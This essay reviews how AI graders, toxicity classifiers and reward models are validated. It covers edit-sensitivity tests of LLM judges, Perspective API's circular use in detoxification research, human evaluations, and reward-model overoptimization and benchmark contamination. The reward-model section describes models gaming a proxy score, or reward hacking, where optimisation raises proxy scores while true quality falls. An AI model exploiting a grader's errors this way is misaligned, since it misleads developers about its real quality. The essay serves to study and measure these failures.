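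A language model from another company may not be different enough to count as a separate method. For *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write survey answers and then rate them on a scale. The variance of its rating errors was 0.21, against 0.87 for a method that rated each answer by its numerical similarity to sample statements. When GPT-4o rated the same answers, its error variance was close to Claude's (a ratio of 0.93). Similar variances do not prove that the two models made the same mistakes, and the gap between the models and the similarity method may partly reflect the models' greater accuracy. But the result is a reason to check whether two language models' errors coincide before counting them as separate methods.

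A matrix can only separate toxicity from the other constructs it includes. The forum team could add comment length or minority dialect, since a filter might be reacting to either. With more constructs, researchers often fit a statistical model instead of comparing correlations by eye. However, *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, which proposes an updated version of the method, reports that these models often fail to converge and that researchers disagree on how to specify them.

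### Known groups and later behaviour

A known-group comparison checks whether a measure separates groups that ought to differ. Thurstone and Chave tested their scale of attitudes toward the church by comparing churchgoers with people who did not attend. People go to church for many reasons, so attendance was not their criterion for attitude, but finding no difference would have been strong evidence against the scale. A difference can also be too large. Cronbach and Meehl would be suspicious of an intelligence question that correlated .95 with age among schoolchildren, because it would be measuring little besides age.

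Gautam and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared ordinary language models with abliterated copies. The forum team could compare comments from threads that moderators had to close against comments from other threads, provided the moderators had not relied on the vendor's score. A program that counts swear words might also pass that test, so the team would still need the matrix.

A measure can also predict what people do later. Edward Strong found that students with high scores for engineering interests were mostly working as engineers 19 years later. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one likely to make people leave a discussion, which also implies a prediction about behaviour. A team could score comments without acting on the scores and see whether people who received high-scoring replies posted less over the next month. If the forum hides high-scoring comments, few people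 will see them and leave because of them, so a good classifier will look like a poor predictor.

These tests are especially useful before and after tuning. Cronbach and Meehl, following Gulliksen, distinguish two outcomes of coaching pupils for an intelligence test. If coaching raises both their scores and their performance at school, that supports the test, but if it raises only their scores, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Likewise, if a developer trains a chatbot against a grader and the chatbot's scores improve, but users report as many harmful answers as before, the developer has found a weakness in the grader.

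Internal consistency, which measures how strongly the parts of a test correlate with one another, is a weaker kind of evidence. Cronbach and Meehl warn that it can be high in a test that measures the wrong thing. It also depends heavily on the items a grader receives. When Zhu simulated graders that were wrong on 4.72% of verdicts and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

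### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

Small edits to a message can show what a classifier's score depends on. Changing "I hope you recover" to "I hope you never recover" makes the message hostile without adding a swear word. Adding "damn" to "that was a good game" does not make it hostile. A filter that has copied a vendor's sensitivity to swearing may get both pairs wrong. The team must decide which edits change a message's toxicity, but it does not have to give every message a toxicity score first.

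Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran this kind of test on seven language models used as automated graders, in what they describe as four domains. The construct was whether a scientific statement claims more than its evidence supports, so the results do not directly concern toxicity. They define two quantities:

- Invariance, a kind of robustness, is the share of meaning-preserving edits after which the grader's verdict stays the same.
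- Construct sensitivity is the share of meaning-changing edits after which the verdict changes. It is not the sensitivity of earlier sections.

A grader that gives every statement the same verdict scores 1 on invariance and 0 on construct sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit scores 0 and 1. Both average 0.5, so reporting only the average would hide the difference between them. Most earlier studies of graders had measured only invariance, for instance by checking whether a grader gives higher scores to longer answers or to the answer presented first.

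Two kinds of edit changed a claim's meaning. Scope edits made a claim cover more cases, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Strength edits made a claim more certain, by removing a word such as "may" or adding one such as "substantially". The control edits changed only formatting, register or word order.

Chen and colleagues had people make the final decision about which edits changed the meaning. Leaving that decision to a language model would have made the study circular, because a blind spot common to language models would have affected both the test and the graders. For the same reason, the models that wrote the edits, the models that checked them and the models under test came from three separate families. Three annotators independently read all 478 pairs, without knowing which sentence was the original or what any model had concluded, and said which sentence,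 if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. Under a rule fixed in advance, the researchers dropped any type of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. The final set kept 246 of the 288 meaning-changing edits and 96 of the 190 control edits.

An earlier version of the procedure kept a meaning-changing edit only if the checking model labeled the edited claim as broader. In one batch, the model rejected all 12 strength edits. This filter would have removed the edits that language models tend to miss, making the graders look better than they were.

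Both quantities depend on the threshold, so the researchers had each grader score statements on a numerical scale, applied the thresholds themselves, and compared the graders at settings where invariance was at least 0.90.

| Grader | Invariance | Construct sensitivity | Scope edits | Strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .917 | .561 | .629 | .500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | .906 | .447 | .474 | .423 |
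| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | .968 | .408 | .474 | .349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | .958 | .309 | .405 | .223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | .906 | .245 | .362 | .140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | .979 | .168 | .239 | .107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | .979 | .093 | .095 | .092 |
| Mean | .945 | .319 | .383 | .262 |

On average, the graders changed their verdict after only 32% of the edits that changed the meaning. Their high invariance is partly due to the threshold the researchers chose, so the finding is their low construct sensitivity at that level. All seven graders did better on scope edits than on strength edits, by an average of 12 points (95% interval 5 to 19). They did worst on edits that removed a hedge, changing their verdict only 21% of the time.

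Some of the missed edits may be less serious than they look, because a grader can score the edited sentence differently and still return the same verdict if both scores fall on the same side of the threshold. Noise is probably a smaller problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same score only 41% of the time when it regraded a sentence, but its verdict changed after only about 8% of the control edits, so noise can't account for most of its 56%. All seven graders are small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better. The results are also pooled across the four domains, so they don't show whether the pattern holds in each.

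The researchers report in the paper's abstract that instructing a model to be accurate has opposite effects on scope and strength. This result should be disregarded because the body of the paper makes clear that they never ran the experiment. They also did not test their prediction that combining several graders would raise invariance without raising construct sensitivity.

Chen and colleagues also examined the labels used to validate graders. MT-Bench contains human votes on which of two chatbot answers is better. A simple program given only surface features, such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters, predicted 67.4% of the votes, compared with 50% for guessing. Style may have influenced the voters, or the better answers may also have tended to have different surface features. Either way, a grader could agree with these votes much more often than chance without judging quality.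 A team can run this check on labels it already has, and a grader's agreement with those labels means little unless it is clearly higher than the surface-only program's.

### What evaluators should disclose

Readers can judge such evidence only if the developer describes how they built the grader. Chehbouni and colleagues propose five "cards" with 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a grader. The cards cover the context of use, the evaluation criteria, the prototyping stage, the final model and prompt, and the evaluation of the scores. Evaluators would state what their criteria leave out, whose values the criteria reflect, and what harm a wrong result could cause.

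The questions about prototyping are the most useful for spotting circular validation. Evaluators would disclose which models, prompts and settings they tried, the results of the tuning, and any changes they made to the criteria. They would also explain how they decided when to stop and which tests of validity and reliability they ran. The forum team would have to report that it tried many cut-offs, kept the one that agreed best with the vendor, and then stopped, so readers would know what the 96% meant.

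Chehbouni and colleagues point out that the usual final check, correlating a grader's scores with a chosen reference, covers only one aspect of validity. But they suggest using a prototyping dataset of random and difficult cases both to improve the grader and to assess its validity, which makes it easy to reuse the same cases for both. None of the 45 questions directly addresses whether the final test items were used at all in tuning. Chehbouni and colleagues also do not test whether filling in the cards leads people to build better graders.

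### When to stop, and who decides

Construct validation has no natural end, because someone can always think of another prediction to test. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack finds that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validation and that, as a result, the validity of many popular measures is unknown. An open-ended process also gives developers room to explain away failures. Cronbach and Meehl warn that a developer who blames the theory whenever test results contradict it is heading for "delusion", unless they go on to test a better theory.

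A developer can limit the work by validating one use of the score and writing down beforehand what result would count as failure. Chen and colleagues did this for the difference between scope and strength edits, which they planned to report as refuted if it was below 10 points. Campbell and Fiske accept agreement between two clearly different methods as the minimum evidence that measures of a construct converge. Testing can also stop early after a bad failure. For example, a filter that tracks profanity better than toxicity needs more work whatever the remaining tests would show.

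These tests take less work than it first appears. Three annotators reading 478 pairs make 1,434 judgements, compared with the 9,300 labels needed to estimate a filter's sensitivity in the earlier example. Edit tests take little work for rare harms because the team writes the harmful examples instead of searching for them. However, they do not measure how often the classifier fails on real traffic, which still requires a random sample. A matrix like the one above needs perhaps 400 comments with two ratings each, which would give the .55 correlation a standard error of about .035. The sample must contain enough toxic comments, because a narrow range of toxicity lowers every correlation that involves toxicity. Testing predictions of later behaviour takes months and requires access to user records, so a small team may have to leave it out.

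The harder objection is that the tests also depend on human judgements. Someone has to decide that an edit makes a message more toxic, or that a classifier should separate toxicity from profanity. In Chen and colleagues' study, the annotators disagreed about whether adding a short explanation of a term changed what a sentence claimed. In one batch of 46 sentence pairs, one annotator thought the explanation changed the claim in 32, while the other two almost never thought so. Cronbach and Meehl accept that people who define a construct differently cannot share a validation. If one psychologist counts only open attacks as aggression and another includes suppressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test fails and the second that it works.

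People often find it easier to compare two messages than to judge one alone. Most would agree that adding "never" to "I hope you recover" makes it more hostile, even if they disagree about how hostile a message must be to count as toxic. In Chen and colleagues' study, the annotators agreed on about 89% of the meaning-changing edits. But the researchers dropped the types of edit with low agreement, so their results apply mainly to clear cases. A toxicity test built the same way would leave out much of the friendly swearing and sarcasm that people disagree about. For those comments, a developer can report how the classifier behaves under each definition of toxicity, but the platform has to choose which definition to enforce.

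## Toxicity classifiers: do gains on one tool show up in human judgement?

When a developer adjusts a language model until Perspective API gives its output lower toxicity scores, readers may also find the output less toxic, or the model may only have learned to avoid harmless text that Perspective scores too high. Researchers have tuned models to Perspective's scores since about 2020, and a few teams then asked people to read the output.

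### What Perspective measures

Perspective scores comments for toxicity and five related attributes, such as insult and threat. Under Jigsaw's full definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the people who labelled the training comments followed a looser rule that required only one of the two. They also cite an experiment that casts doubt on the link between toxicity and leaving, in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time on social media.

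Researchers disagree about what a toxicity score means. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, call it a calibrated probability, so a comment scoring 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scoring 0.5, but not necessarily nastier. Hartmann and colleagues object that the score matches no real-world quantity, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Both can be right, because a probability calibrated on that dataset can be wrong where toxic comments are rarer. If 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in the balanced dataset are toxic, only about 2% of those scoring 0.7 would be toxic on a forum with similar comments but an overall toxicity rate of 1%.

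The score has no natural cut-off either. Many researchers call a text toxic if it scores above 0.5, others use 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues find that papers often don't report their choice. Welbl and colleagues advise a cut-off of 0.7 to 0.9 for moderating comments.

### How the loop closed

In 2020 a research team used Perspective to build RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* describes how the team picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's score range, split each into a prompt and a continuation, and scored both parts. To test a language model, a researcher has it continue each prompt 25 times and scores the results with Perspective. A common measure is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5. This measure is strict,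 because a model whose continuations score above 0.5 only 2% of the time has about a 40% chance of producing at least one in 25 attempts.

Researchers then built methods to do well on this test. DExperts, from 2021, steers a language model with two others, one fine-tuned on toxic text and one on non-toxic text, and favours words to which the non-toxic model gives a higher probability than the toxic one does. Its developers graded it with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues write that its training labels came from Perspective's scores, while *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) traces them to a dataset that Jigsaw released. If the labels came from that dataset, DExperts learned from the same kind of labels as Perspective, so it would share habits of Jigsaw's annotators but not necessarily errors specific to Perspective.

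Other teams used Perspective to filter language models' training data. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues found, 29 use it mainly for this purpose. A model rarely writes kinds of text it has never seen, so removing harmless text that Perspective wrongly flagged lowers the toxicity score that Perspective later gives the model. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this hides the tool's systematic errors in both filtering and evaluation.

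The survey can't show how common the full loop is, because it put each paper in a single category, even if the paper used Perspective both to filter and to grade. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is qualitative. Measuring how much the loop inflates results would require experiments that include human readers.

### Detoxifying a model and asking people

Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the most thorough of these experiments. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried three ways of making it less toxic:

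- Data filtering: they removed every document that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 and trained a new model on the rest. This left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.
- Output filtering: the model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier stopped it at the first one scoring below 0.01. If none did, the researchers kept the lowest-scoring one.
- Steering: a method called PPLM nudged the model's internal activations away from directions that a small toxicity classifier had learned to recognise.

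They chose Perspective for data filtering because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation, so they were deliberately tuning to the reference tool. For output filtering, they fine-tuned BERT, an older Google language model, on the Civil Comments dataset because they wanted to avoid using Perspective both to filter outputs and to evaluate them.

That only partly removed the circularity. Hugging Face's *unbiased toxic roberta* page, which describes a family of toxicity classifiers, records that Jigsaw used Civil Comments for a public competition in 2019. Hartmann and colleagues note that toxicity labels in benchmarks usually come from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's own training data. So although the BERT filter was a different program from Perspective, its labels probably reflect much the same idea of toxicity. The small classifier used for steering was trained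 on another Jigsaw competition dataset.

All three methods lowered the automatic scores. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

| Version of the model | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 16% | 87% | 44% |
| Data filtered at 0.2 | 9% | 63% | 28% |
| Data filtered at 0.1 | 11% | 56% | 20% |
| Data filtered at 0.05 | 4% | 41% | 17% |
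| Output filter only | 1% | 31% | 5% |
| Data filtered at 0.05, output filter | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| The same, with steering | 0% | 8% | 1% |

The output filter reduced toxicity more than even the strictest data filter, although it did not use Perspective. This suggests that the gains did not come only from fitting one program's quirks, but the evidence is weaker if both classifiers were trained on similar labels.

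Welbl and colleagues then collected human ratings of 300 continuations for each version of the model. At least three people rated each continuation, following Perspective's own annotation instructions with small changes. Highly scored continuations were rare, so the researchers sampled more of them and weighted the ratings to compensate. On average, raters found the tuned models less toxic, and across the methods the average human rating mostly fell as the average automatic score fell.

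The human ratings are less precise than a sample of 300 continuations per version suggests. Only about 105 of the 300 came from the lowest quarter of the score range, which holds nearly all the output of a strongly filtered model. One or two toxic texts in that group would noticeably change the human average. Raters also often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). They were unsure, for example, how to treat sarcasm, neutral reports of crimes, and rudeness towards Nazis.

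### False alarms after detoxification

Readers disagreed with Perspective most about the texts it scored highest. After strong detoxification, they judged most continuations scoring above 0.75 to be harmless. For the version with all three methods, this finding rests on only three texts, because the researchers found no others with scores that high.

The share of a tool's flags that are wrong can rise simply because a model produces less toxic text, so the rise does not show that the model learned to evade the tool. Suppose a tool flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs are toxic, the tool flags 80 of them and 18 harmless texts, so 18% of its flags are wrong. If detoxification leaves only 10 toxic outputs in 1,000, the tool flags 8 of them and about 20 harmless texts, so 71% of its flags are wrong. The tool is as accurate as before on each kind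 of text. In this example it also understates the improvement, since the flag rate falls from 9.8% to 2.8% while true toxicity falls from 10% to 1%.

Further tuning becomes less useful once most flagged texts are harmless, because a developer can then lower the flag rate much further only by stopping the model from writing harmless text that the tool wrongly flags. Welbl and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and say it is unclear whether even lower scores would mean less toxicity as people judge it.

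The researchers found a clue to what the model would lose in the words its flagged continuations contained. Among the unfiltered model's flagged continuations (those scoring above 0.5), 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. For the model trained on data filtered at 0.05, 30.2% of flagged continuations contained it. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The filtered model may not have used these words more often, since their share would also rise if most other kinds of flagged text had disappeared. Not all of these texts were false alarms. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

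Perspective's scores were more clearly misleading for prompts taken from tweets. The unfiltered model produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored above 0.5 for 72% of prompts in African-American English, compared with 59% of prompts in White-aligned English. Human raters gave the two groups nearly the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. After filtering at 0.05, Perspective's scores still differed, at 22% against 14%, while the human averages were 0.02 and 0.04. With 100 continuations per group and standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, the raters could have missed a modest difference, but their ratings did not support the large one in Perspective's scores.

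The researchers also measured how well Perspective ranked individual texts from each version. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.49 for the unfiltered model and 0.30 for the model trained on data filtered at 0.05, while the BERT classifier's correlation fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. This would be expected if filtering with a tool removes the toxicity that the tool detects well. But when BERT filtered the original model's outputs, BERT's own correlation rose slightly, to 0.62, and Perspective's fell to 0.35. With all three methods combined, Perspective's correlation was again 0.49. Each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so chance alone probably doesn't explain these changes, and neither does any simple account of tuning to a tool.

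Tuning also made models worse in ways that toxicity scores don't measure. The model trained on data filtered at 0.05 predicted ordinary web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Filtering also worsened the model's predictions of tweets in African-American English more than those in White-aligned English, and of text about women actors more than text about men. Readers would not have noticed these problems from single continuations, which they found about as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

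### A second human test, on seven models

Suau and colleagues, mostly at Apple, tested a method called AURA that changes a finished model instead of its training data. They gave each model 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from a Jigsaw dataset and measured how well each neuron's activation separated the two groups. AURA then multiplies the output of every neuron with an AUC above 0.5 by

1 − 2 × (AUC − 0.5).

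It leaves a neuron with an AUC of 0.5 alone, halves one with an AUC of 0.75, and would silence a perfect detector.

The researchers graded the models on RealToxicityPrompts with a public classifier instead of Perspective, because Jigsaw might change or discontinue Perspective. They say they checked other classifiers' training data to avoid overlap with the data they had used to select the neurons. But they selected the neurons with Jigsaw's 2018 dataset, and they list this classifier as trained on Jigsaw's 2018, 2019 and 2020 competition data. The labels used to guide the intervention and those used to train the grader therefore share an origin, and may cover some of the same comments.

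The human evaluation is more independent. The researchers took 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts and had each of seven models continue them with and without AURA. Five people compared each pair and said which continuation, if either, contained more rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. In the table, an automatic reduction of 2× means the measured toxicity halved.

| Model | Automatic reduction | AURA less toxic | Original less toxic | Equal |
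|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.3× | 28% | 23% | 49% |
| Falcon-40B | 1.6× | 34% | 15% | 51% |
| MPT-30B | 1.6× | 31% | 13% | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.7× | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| MPT-7B | 1.8× | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| Falcon-7B | 2.1× | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2× | 37% | 12% | 51% |

On average, people found the AURA version less toxic in 35% of comparisons and the original less toxic in 14%. Models whose automatic toxicity scores fell more also tended to have a larger lead in the human comparisons. The rank correlation is 0.79, which is strong but uncertain with only seven models. This is good evidence that gains on a grader that shares its origins with the tuning data can reflect improvements that readers notice.

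The size of the gain is less certain. Suau and colleagues say that people found AURA's continuations about half as toxic, but the comparisons show only how often one text seemed less toxic than the other, so a slight improvement counts as much as a large one. They also mark the result for every model as statistically significant, but they tested whether the three possible answers were equally common, and a large number of "equal" answers is enough to pass that test. For GPT2-XL, the relevant comparison is 28 answers against 23, and 51 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly more than half the time. The other six models show a clear lead for AURA.

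AURA also made the text less coherent. People preferred the original for coherence in 32% of comparisons and the AURA version in 14%, and coherence fell more often where toxicity fell. Some of the drop in toxicity may therefore come from continuations that go off topic rather than express the same thought less offensively.

### Two classifiers with the same ancestor

A researcher who doesn't want to rely on Perspective alone may check its results with a second classifier. Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) did this in *Why So Toxic?*, a study of chatbots. Perspective's labels matched those of the ToxicBert classifier on 96.1% of items, and those of a classifier built for dialogue safety on 78.9%.

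ToxicBert is probably one of the Detoxify models, judging by its name, so its high agreement with Perspective may partly result from both being trained on Jigsaw's data.

Three of the researchers also labelled 950 chatbot queries and responses themselves, and Si and colleagues compared each classifier with the majority view.

| Classifier | Agreement with Perspective | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
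| Perspective | – | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| ToxicBert | 96.1% | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Dialogue safety classifier | 78.9% | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

Agreement with Perspective was a poor guide to how well a classifier matched the researchers' judgement. ToxicBert almost always agreed with Perspective, yet the researchers considered more than half of the texts it flagged harmless. The classifier that agreed least with Perspective was the most precise, although it missed nearly three-quarters of the toxic texts.

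The agreement figures can't show how many mistakes Perspective and ToxicBert share, because they seem to come from a different set of texts than the human labels. Perspective matched the human labels about 93% of the time. Together with its precision and recall, this implies that it flagged about 9% of the labelled texts, and that the dialogue classifier flagged about 3%. Two classifiers with those rates would agree on at least 88% of the texts, but the agreement figure is 78.9%. Perspective's 93% is also unimpressive, because a program that never flagged anything would have matched about 92% of the labels.

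Suau and colleagues made a broader comparison while looking for a replacement for Perspective. They measured each classifier's agreement with Perspective using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The classifier trained on Jigsaw's data scored 0.66, while six classifiers trained on other data scored between 0.01 and 0.47.

Shared origins explain only part of that difference. Several of the six were built to detect hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity, and they flagged very different shares of the texts. The one with a kappa of 0.01 flagged 6% of the texts, while Perspective flagged 56%. With flag rates that far apart, its kappa could not have exceeded about 0.10. The classifier with the highest kappa of the six was trained on a dataset of offensive tweets and reached 0.47, when its flag rate allowed at most 0.58. A classifier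 with different origins can therefore agree with Perspective fairly well if it was built to detect something similar, and that agreement is better evidence than ToxicBert's.

### When the tool changed

Jigsaw's unannounced updates allowed another test of gains on Perspective, since researchers could score the same text with an old and a new version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic in 2020 no longer did, while 232 newly counted as toxic. The paper reports a net fall of 49%, but its counts of 21,744 toxic prompts before and 11,676 after give a fall of 46%.

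Many of the changes look like corrections. The toxicity score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. In 2020, a developer could have lowered a model's toxicity score by training it to avoid harmless text like this. The newer version also detected misspelled swear words that the older one had missed.

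The updates also affected comparisons between models. The HELM benchmark scored each language model when the model was added, so its table mixed scores from several versions of Perspective. When the researchers rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models, the share of outputs counted as toxic changed for 13 of them, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same. The top-ranked models were hardly affected.

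The same team rescored text from six models, most built to reduce toxicity. For one method, UDDIA, the average of the highest score per prompt fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, only months after its developers had published the first figure. If another team had compared its newly scored output with the published figure, it could have claimed a gain of almost 10 points that came entirely from the Perspective update. Most of the methods still kept their relative positions, so their advantage did not depend on one version's mistakes. But the new version is closely related to the old one, so this stability is much weaker evidence than a human comparison.

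### What researchers can still check

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes Perspective's closure to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. Jigsaw offers no help moving to another tool. Perspective will stop scoring new text after 31 December 2026, so nobody will be able to repeat the experiments of Welbl and colleagues exactly.

Hartmann and colleagues have saved what they could. Between May and August 2026 they ran 77 public datasets through Perspective and released scores for 5.9 million texts. The archive contains scores, the date of each query and an identifier for each text, but not the texts themselves, which researchers must get from the original datasets. It supports several kinds of check:

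- Some of the datasets already have human labels, including nearly 2 million texts from Civil Comments, so researchers can still measure Perspective's errors on them. Many of those labels follow Jigsaw's own scheme, and new labels from people using another definition would be more informative.
- Anyone who builds a new classifier can measure how closely it follows Perspective, and whether it repeats Perspective's known mistakes.
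- For RealToxicityPrompts, researchers can compare the 2026 scores with those published in 2020.

The archive lists outputs from some detoxification methods, but not from DExperts or the models of Welbl and colleagues. People can still label any text that survives, but no one will be able to check a reported gain on Perspective if both the text and its scores are lost.

An experiment to settle the dispute would now need a different tool, ideally a classifier with public weights that nobody can change partway through. A team would tune one copy of a language model to the classifier and another to labels from people who used a different definition of toxicity and never saw the classifier's scores. Each copy should improve by about the same amount on its own target. The original model and both copies would then continue the same prompts, and readers would judge a random sample of the continuations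 blind.

The team should compare the classifier's sensitivity and specificity on each version's output, as well as the average ratings. If both stay the same after tuning, the classifier's scores still track real toxicity, and a correction like Rogan-Gladen's can recover the true rate of toxicity. If sensitivity falls, the classifier misses a larger share of the remaining toxic text. If specificity rises, some of the apparent gain came from producing less of the harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags. Welbl and colleagues collected ratings that could have supported this comparison, but they report averages, correlations and false alarms at high scores instead.

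The readers' workload would be manageable. If they found 10% of the original model's continuations toxic and 4% of a tuned version's, 1,200 continuations from each would measure the drop to within about 2 points. Three versions with three readers per text would require 10,800 judgements, compared with roughly 7,200 in the study by Welbl and colleagues. Measuring sensitivity would require more toxic texts, because only about 48 of the tuned version's 1,200 continuations would be toxic. That would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 11 points, so the team would have to add high-scoring texts with known weights or accept that it could detect only a large fall.

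## Reward models: does benchmark accuracy predict better trained models?

The detoxification experiments tuned language models towards one narrow score. Developers also train chatbots towards a much broader score from a reward model, a program that rates how good an answer is. They often choose the reward model by its benchmark score. The argument that a tool's errors cancel in a ranking supports this choice only if nobody has tuned the reward models towards the benchmark, but some developers have.

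### How a reward model learns

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. It learns from preference pairs, each of which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better by a person or a program. The standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the two scores r₁ and r₂ into a probability that the first answer is the better one:

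P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Training adjusts the weights to make the marked choices as probable as possible. A one-point lead in score gives a probability of 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

A benchmark consists of more pairs like these, and a reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. Developers then use the reward model in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a chatbot generates n answers to a prompt and the user sees the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called PPO, changes the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

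Both uses favour answers that the reward model overrates. If one of 16 answers is bad but gets the highest score, best-of-n selection will pick it. A benchmark that compares two fixed answers may contain few such cases.

### When one model sets the labels and the marks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect with GPT-3 models at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these pairs, optimised a chatbot against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. Researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxies so that the proxies can't fully capture it, just as reward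 models can't fully capture complex human preferences, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains.

As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. To measure the amount of optimisation, the researchers used the KL divergence between the original and the optimised chatbot, which is zero when both give every answer with the same probability and grows as they move apart. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the change in gold score:

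- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how strongly further optimisation cancels it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of experiments with up to 60,000.

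The fall in the gold score requires proxy errors that grow as answers become less like the training examples. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. If the proxy's score were instead the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any apparent gain would be real and the gold score would keep rising.

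The experiment also tested whether a proxy's loss on held-out pairs predicts how well it withstands optimisation. The researchers expected two proxies with equal loss to withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

A synthetic gold standard cannot show where human approval peaks. The proxies and the gold model were all built on GPT-3, and if they all overrate long answers, the gold score will keep rising as answers grow longer than readers want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models could prevent their results from applying in real settings. They also did not capture any mismatch between what labellers choose and what people want.

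Researchers still use the design. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a public reward model as the gold standard for three others, each choosing among up to 405 answers. The model that gave its own choices the highest scores made the choices with the lowest gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. It adds that Gao and colleagues never found a clear law for how the amount of preference data affects the curves.

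### RewardBench and the prompts in its rivals' training data

*RewardBench* (2024) gave developers a public leaderboard for reward models. The benchmark contains prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. Later that year, its maintainers told the makers of the top-ranked model that some of the model's training prompts might also be in the benchmark. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) then counted how many of the benchmark's 2,985 prompts shared a run of about seven or more words with a prompt in popular training sets.

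| Training set | RewardBench prompts matched | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 27% |
| Skywork 80K, original | 673 | 23% |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned | 460 | 15% |
| Nectar | 381 | 13% |

The maintainers suspected that the language model that wrote many of the Skywork prompts had itself seen the benchmark's prompts in training.

When Liu and colleagues removed about 5,000 overlapping pairs and retrained their two reward models, the scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 and from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing the remaining matches made almost no further difference. Changes this small could be chance, but they give no sign that the overlap had inflated the scores. A shared prompt does not reveal the correct answer, because the reward model still has to compare two responses it may never have seen. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences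 that conflicted with the benchmark's.

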